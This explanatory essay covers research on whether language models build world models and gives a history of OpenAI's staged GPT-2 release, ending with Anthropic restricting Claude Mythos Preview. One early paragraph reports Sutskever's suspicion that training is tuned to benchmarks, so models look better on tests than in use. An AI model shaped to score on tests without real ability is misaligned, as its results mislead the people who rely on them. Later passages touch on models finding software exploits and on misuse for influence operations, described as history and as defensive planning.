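The strongest current systems can do far more than keep track of where a key is in a room. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis had been the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proof the next day, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

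Achievements like this can't test Sutskever's claim, because companies no longer train their models by prediction alone. They add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Sutskever told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he suspected companies design this stage with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than in real use. He also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

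Base models, which have had no training beyond next-token prediction, are a better test. Drożdż and Heilbron gave them pairs of continuations, one in which the character picks up the object from where it is and the other from the wrong place, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. This avoids relying on single random draws. In the Pythia family of models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely better than guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million, about a quarter of GPT-2's size.

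In a second family of models, OLMo 2, further training to follow instructions made models up to 52 percentage points better at stating the answer but didn't improve their choice between continuations. They had already learned to track objects by predicting the next word. Drożdż and Heilbron didn't test GPT-2, so Marcus may have been right that following objects over time "lies outside the scope of GPT-2", but he was wrong if he meant that training a model to predict the next word can't produce this ability.

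### What is inside the networks

A correct answer doesn't show how a network reached it, so researchers also examine the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. In a much-discussed example, researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network of GPT-2's type, on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. It never received a picture of the board. Yet a probe, a simple program that learns to read information from a network's internal numbers, can recover the state of the squares, and altering the network's record of a square changes which moves the network predicts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts this as real but narrow understanding, and warns that a network able to track an Othello board might not be able to track the open-ended world.

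Other networks predict well without anything so orderly inside. One learned to give directions around Manhattan from taxi routes. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that when researchers randomly blocked 1% of the streets, "its performance cratered". It had a patchwork of conflicting guesses, corner by corner, instead of a consistent street map. Another network learned to predict the paths of planets without learning Newton's laws. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares this network with Kepler, who could predict where planets would appear decades before Newton explained why.

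These cases don't refute Sutskever's argument, because a network that predicted every route perfectly, including detours, would need the equivalent of a correct map. But the argument doesn't show much about a network that is only very good at prediction. The Manhattan network had almost no prediction error on ordinary routes, yet it failed in the few cases that required a correct map.

Language models trained on ordinary text and code seem to fall somewhere in between. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of what was in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. Probes of CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters, found no running list of the kind a person might keep. The probes correctly identified which box an object was in less than 30% of the time (guessing would give about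 12%), but whether it was in the box named in the question nearly 90% of the time (against 50% for guessing). The model apparently collected the relevant facts only once it reached the question.

It also handled removals crudely, marking the object as removed but mostly ignoring which box it had come from. Tang and colleagues predicted the mistakes this should cause and then found them. If Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill and an instruction removes the one in Box 0, the model should still list the pill in Box 3. CodeLlama left it out 56% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 left it out 27% of the time. When one instruction removed an object and a later instruction put it back, CodeLlama omitted the object in 62% of cases and Llama 3.1 in only 1%. A shortcut like this can still give the right answer on most ordinary tests, so the near-perfect scores on tidying stories call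 for caution.

### What the sceptics argue now

By June 2025 Marcus had a more precise complaint. *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* argued that language models lack world models, which it defined as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some part of the world. His main example was chess, where ChatGPT could explain correctly that a queen can't jump over a knight and then make that move in a game. The only solid counterexample he knew of was Othello.

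Marcus (2026) conceded more in September 2026, accepting in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's new model creates and uses symbolic world models. ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzle environments, had found that the model wrote itself compact notes on the state of each puzzle. It scored 63% on the test, or 99% with different supporting software. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic models for nearly a decade, called this vindication and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

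Writing things down had helped earlier models too. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track of a changing situation, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, while older models often lost track after several steps. It's hard to say which side this favours, because the notes are symbols of the sort Marcus wanted, but the model produces them one token at a time, as GPT-2 produced its prose.

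Other researchers doubt that text is enough to learn from. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without learning accurately what actions do, and recommends training on records of actions and their results. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model should contain.

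### The five-year forecast

Seabrook's article also compared GPT-2 with the brain. In the passage Simanaitis quotes, the brain has about a hundred billion neurons with trillions of connections between them, and GPT-2 has about one and a half billion connections, or parameters. Seabrook wrote that, at the rate computing was growing, neural networks "could equal the brain's raw processing capacity in five years", which meant by October 2024.

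Simanaitis gives that rate as tenfold a year, or 100,000-fold in five years. Multiplying GPT-2's parameters by 100,000 gives 150 trillion, close to the roughly 100 trillion connections that neuroscientists commonly estimate the brain has. But parameters don't increase in step with computing, because the computing needed to train a network is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. If both grow equally, 100,000 times the computing allows only about 316 times the parameters, or some 470 billion. A few networks did pass a trillion parameters before the deadline, by using only a small part of the network for each token.

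Even an exact match wouldn't have shown whether the forecast came true, because there is no agreed way to convert a number of parameters into processing capacity. Processing capacity is the amount of work done per second, while a parameter is a stored number. Running GPT-2 on a faster chip makes it process more text per second without adding any parameters. The brain's connections also keep changing as a person thinks, whereas GPT-2's parameters stay fixed once training ends.

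Parameter counts are also a poor guide to what a network can do. Drożdż and Heilbron cite earlier research in which text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed a test of tracking objects in boxes, while a 13-billion-parameter model with extensive training on computer code passed. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which matched people on the tidying stories, had trained on 300 billion tokens, many times the number in GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of web pages.

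## Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and what the delay showed

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions and gave no date for the larger ones. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. The announcement was more tentative than the newspaper reports, which said the model's creators thought it too dangerous to release.

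### The staged release

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing a model in steps, from smaller versions to larger ones, and studying the risks between steps. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the company's own account of the process. OpenAI published the version with 124 million parameters in February, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

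A company can refuse to release a model at all. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives Google's image generator Imagen as an example. Under partner-only access, only a few chosen outsiders can use the model. A staged release is supposed to end with anyone able to download the full model. OpenAI combined this with partner access for GPT-2, letting researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies and the universities of Oregon and Texas study the larger versions before releasing them to the public.

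Seabrook's article appeared between the August and November releases of GPT-2. A common charge that year was that withholding the model was a publicity stunt. Commentators on the article don't say how Seabrook handled that charge.

OpenAI argued for waiting on the grounds that larger models write more convincingly, and that convincing machine text makes fake news, impersonation and spam cheaper to produce. It also argued that a delay would give other people time to prepare and would have few drawbacks.

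### Did larger models convince more readers?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested the three larger versions of GPT-2 for OpenAI. The company generated 300 news stories with each version, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10. The last column below shows their scores converted back to an average rating per question.

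| Parameters | Public release | Credibility (1 to 10) | Average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | May | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The medium model scored significantly lower than the other two. The difference between the two largest was small enough to be chance, although one had twice as many parameters. Any advantage the full model had was mostly in its best stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version.

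The evidence supports the premise up to 774 million parameters but gives it little support beyond that. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. The small increase also means that the 774-million-parameter model, public since August, already posed most of whatever danger GPT-2 posed to newspaper readers. The study was narrow, though, because every story came from the same opening sentence. Kreps and McCain also tested the models in separate surveys, one after another, so some of the differences may come from who answered each survey.

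### Did convincing text make deception cheaper?

In February OpenAI had listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been easier to generate and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

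An earlier Cornell experiment seemed to support this. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the *Times*. But a person had chosen the GPT-2 samples. In the version Solaiman and colleagues describe, each model wrote twenty continuations and someone kept the three or four most readable. A propagandist working this way would still have to read about six articles to find one worth posting, which may be quicker than writing one but isn't automatic.

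Liberman thought Seabrook's results undermined OpenAI's reason for withholding the model. In remarks that New Savanna quoted, he suspected that malicious fakes would "routinely exhibit significant 'world modelling failures'", like those involving the overcoats and ships in Seabrook's samples.

Liberman was right that GPT-2's stories would contain mistakes, but probably wrong to expect the mistakes to protect readers. Kreps and McCain found that many people noticed an inaccuracy and explained it away because the rest of the story seemed plausible. One reader of the medium model's output objected that it had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several readers suspected fake news, but none of them said they thought a machine had written it.

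A more serious objection is that propagandists may not be short of text. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain note that misinformation seldom changes people's minds. They thought an imitation of a fringe website was a more likely misuse than a fake *Times* article, and worried that large amounts of such material would make people stop listening to any news. Propagandists would also have to get the material past the platforms, and a language model doesn't help them hide the signs outside the text that platforms look for. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, these include how many accounts share an internet address and how fast they post.

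OpenAI's partners at Middlebury showed that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda. To find out whether anyone was attempting such misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation. It found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that they were writing the code to do it. Talk of misuse had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the earlier interest to press coverage of the February announcement, which would mean that OpenAI's public warning about misuse had briefly attracted potential misusers.

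By November OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reassuring about amateurs, but it is much weaker evidence about state agencies and organised criminals, who don't plan in public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The delay also wasn't a full test of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partners could use it for most of that time.

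### How much time did the delay buy?

The delay could work only until someone else published an equivalent model, and other groups were soon building their own. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved, Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000.

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI began work in April on Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 designed to write fake news, and announced it in late May. They kept the largest version off the web, but the lead author, Rowan Zellers, sent it to researchers who asked by e-mail, vetting them only by searching for their names on Google.

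In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing from Google, and had never worked with this type of network before. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, spoke to him about Russian disinformation but did not quite persuade him. Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued that GPT-2 itself was unlikely to do much harm, but that AI researchers needed to get used to caution before they built something that could. Leahy decided not to publish his model, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

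In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated its work. The Grover team released their largest model in September. When Seabrook's article appeared in October, anyone determined to have a model of that size could already get one elsewhere.

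Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" and estimates that it kept a model like GPT-2 from malicious users for about four to seven months. Some of that delay depended on one student taking a phone call and on other laboratories choosing to cooperate.

### What could others do with the time?

The most obvious preparation was software to detect synthetic text. OpenAI's best detector distinguished the full GPT-2's output from human writing with about 95% accuracy in a test where half of the texts were synthetic. On most websites the proportion would have been far lower, so a larger share of the texts the detector flagged would have been human writing.

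Suppose a website receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of synthetic text will flag 95 of them. Assume that it also wrongly flags 5% of human text, which is 495 of the other 9,900. The share of its flags that are right is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%$$

About five of every six people the website flagged would have written their own text. OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector used on its own, and had estimated in August that a usable one would need 99.9% to 99.99%. If the detector were 99.9% accurate on both human and machine text, about 91% of the flags in this example would be correct.

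The detector also needed around 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy, more than many social media posts contain. Fine-tuning the generator made detection even harder.

The way a model chooses its words also affects detection, but in opposite ways for people and software. A common setting limits the model to its 40 most likely next tokens. A simple OpenAI detector based on word counts caught the full model with 93% accuracy under this setting and 74% without it. Human judges, in a study that Solaiman and colleagues cite, had more trouble detecting text produced under this kind of restriction. The text that best fools readers may therefore be the easiest for software to catch, which is a reason to use both human judges and software.

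A tool called GLTR, which displays how predictable each word is, raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting synthetic text from 54% to 72%. Researchers did learn something during the months of delay, but mostly they learned that detection would be difficult.

Critics thought that withholding the model had slowed work on detecting machine-written text. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that large models were the best tools for identifying their own output, so withholding them slowed defence more than replication. Zellers went further and told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it".

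OpenAI had partly answered Cohen's objection in May by publishing about 250,000 output samples for each version and setting it tested, including the versions it was still withholding. Anyone could train a detector on those samples, but outsiders couldn't fine-tune the full model to see how an attacker might evade detection, so the objection still had merit. Openness also has a drawback, because publishing a detector lets attackers practise against it, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published its own.

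### The cost of waiting, and the charge of a stunt

The delay seems to have done little practical harm. Programmers built code completion, grammar correction and text games on the smaller versions while they waited. But negotiations with partners took a long time and led to agreements with only four institutions. More broadly, Solaiman's later paper describes how a company gains influence over what outsiders can find out when it alone decides who may study its model, and how researchers at poorer institutions can't simply build their own.

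A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be after publicity. Journalists had been able to try the full model when most researchers could not, which made the reaction worse.

The first complaint is partly justified. GPT-2 used known methods on a larger scale, and it was only slightly better than the previous best model on one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text. But a slightly better average score can accompany a noticeable change in what a model writes, and OpenAI was concerned about the writing. One senior employee told Shevlane about generating fake news on a laptop in an airport and realising how good it had become.

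Shevlane's interviews show that OpenAI's motives were mixed. The same employee said that the company withheld the model because of possible misuse, but also as "a symbolic thing", to see what would happen if a laboratory broke with the habit of publishing everything. Google had just mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting application of similar work, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others did. OpenAI did want attention, but for an argument about publishing as well as for its model. The two are hard to separate, because calling a model newly dangerous also implies that it is a technical advance.

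Other critics accepted the aim of the staged release but doubted that GPT-2 warranted it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that it wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. Clark defended it as practice, arguing that AI researchers would need examples to learn from if they were ever to handle something with much higher stakes, and that somebody had to create the first ones. Proof that GPT-2 was harmless wouldn't refute this argument, but the same argument could justify withholding almost anything, and too many false alarms would make the practice worthless.

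### Second thoughts

In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution relative to" the apparent power of such systems, and attributed it to an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company, disputed this. He replied that none of the decision had rested on that assumption, and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He feared that the company was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

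Brundage's description fits May to November better than February, when OpenAI had not yet announced any further steps. But the original case for withholding GPT-2 was about spam and fake news, and its premises didn't require a sudden leap to human-level AI.

Clark was more self-critical. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he wrote that forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that he and others had a poor record of judging the timing, scale and severity of those risks. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

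In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. They had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text, and invent names and biographies for social media accounts. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of misuse about five years earlier. But it found that none of the operations had meaningfully increased its audience by using the models, which fits the objection that writing was never a propagandist's main difficulty.

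### Claude Mythos Preview

Most companies didn't copy the staged release. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers, and others kept their largest models closed. The image generator Stable Diffusion began a staged release in 2022, but its parameters leaked twelve days later.

In April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark and other former OpenAI employees had founded, restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two decisions. Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar help. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it did not release a smaller version for the public to try first.

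A fake news story does harm only if people believe it and act on it, which is hard to measure even afterwards. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, is easier to test because it either works or doesn't. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In tests on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, where Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. OpenAI had no comparable evidence in February 2019, only striking samples and a plausible story about how people might use them. The credibility scores came months after the decision.

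The figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic, but programmers elsewhere had noticed that AI tools in general were getting better at this work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-generated security reports had been obviously wrong or low in quality until about a month earlier, when "the world switched".

Anthropic's delay also had a clearer purpose. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw. No similar fix can stop people from believing a plausible article, and nine months of warnings about GPT-2 probably changed few people's reading habits.

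Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that automatic safeguards block answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and usually pass the request to a weaker model. Only vetted partners could use its counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first and to adjust the safeguards after the launch. OpenAI couldn't have adjusted safeguards on GPT-2 after release, because people had downloaded the parameters to their own computers. OpenAI asked them in the licence to use the model "responsibly", and Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce it.

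Anthropic faced the same difficulty with competitors that OpenAI had. The programmer Simon Willison thought the caution over Mythos Preview was probably justified, but he pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws. He wanted OpenAI to join the effort too.
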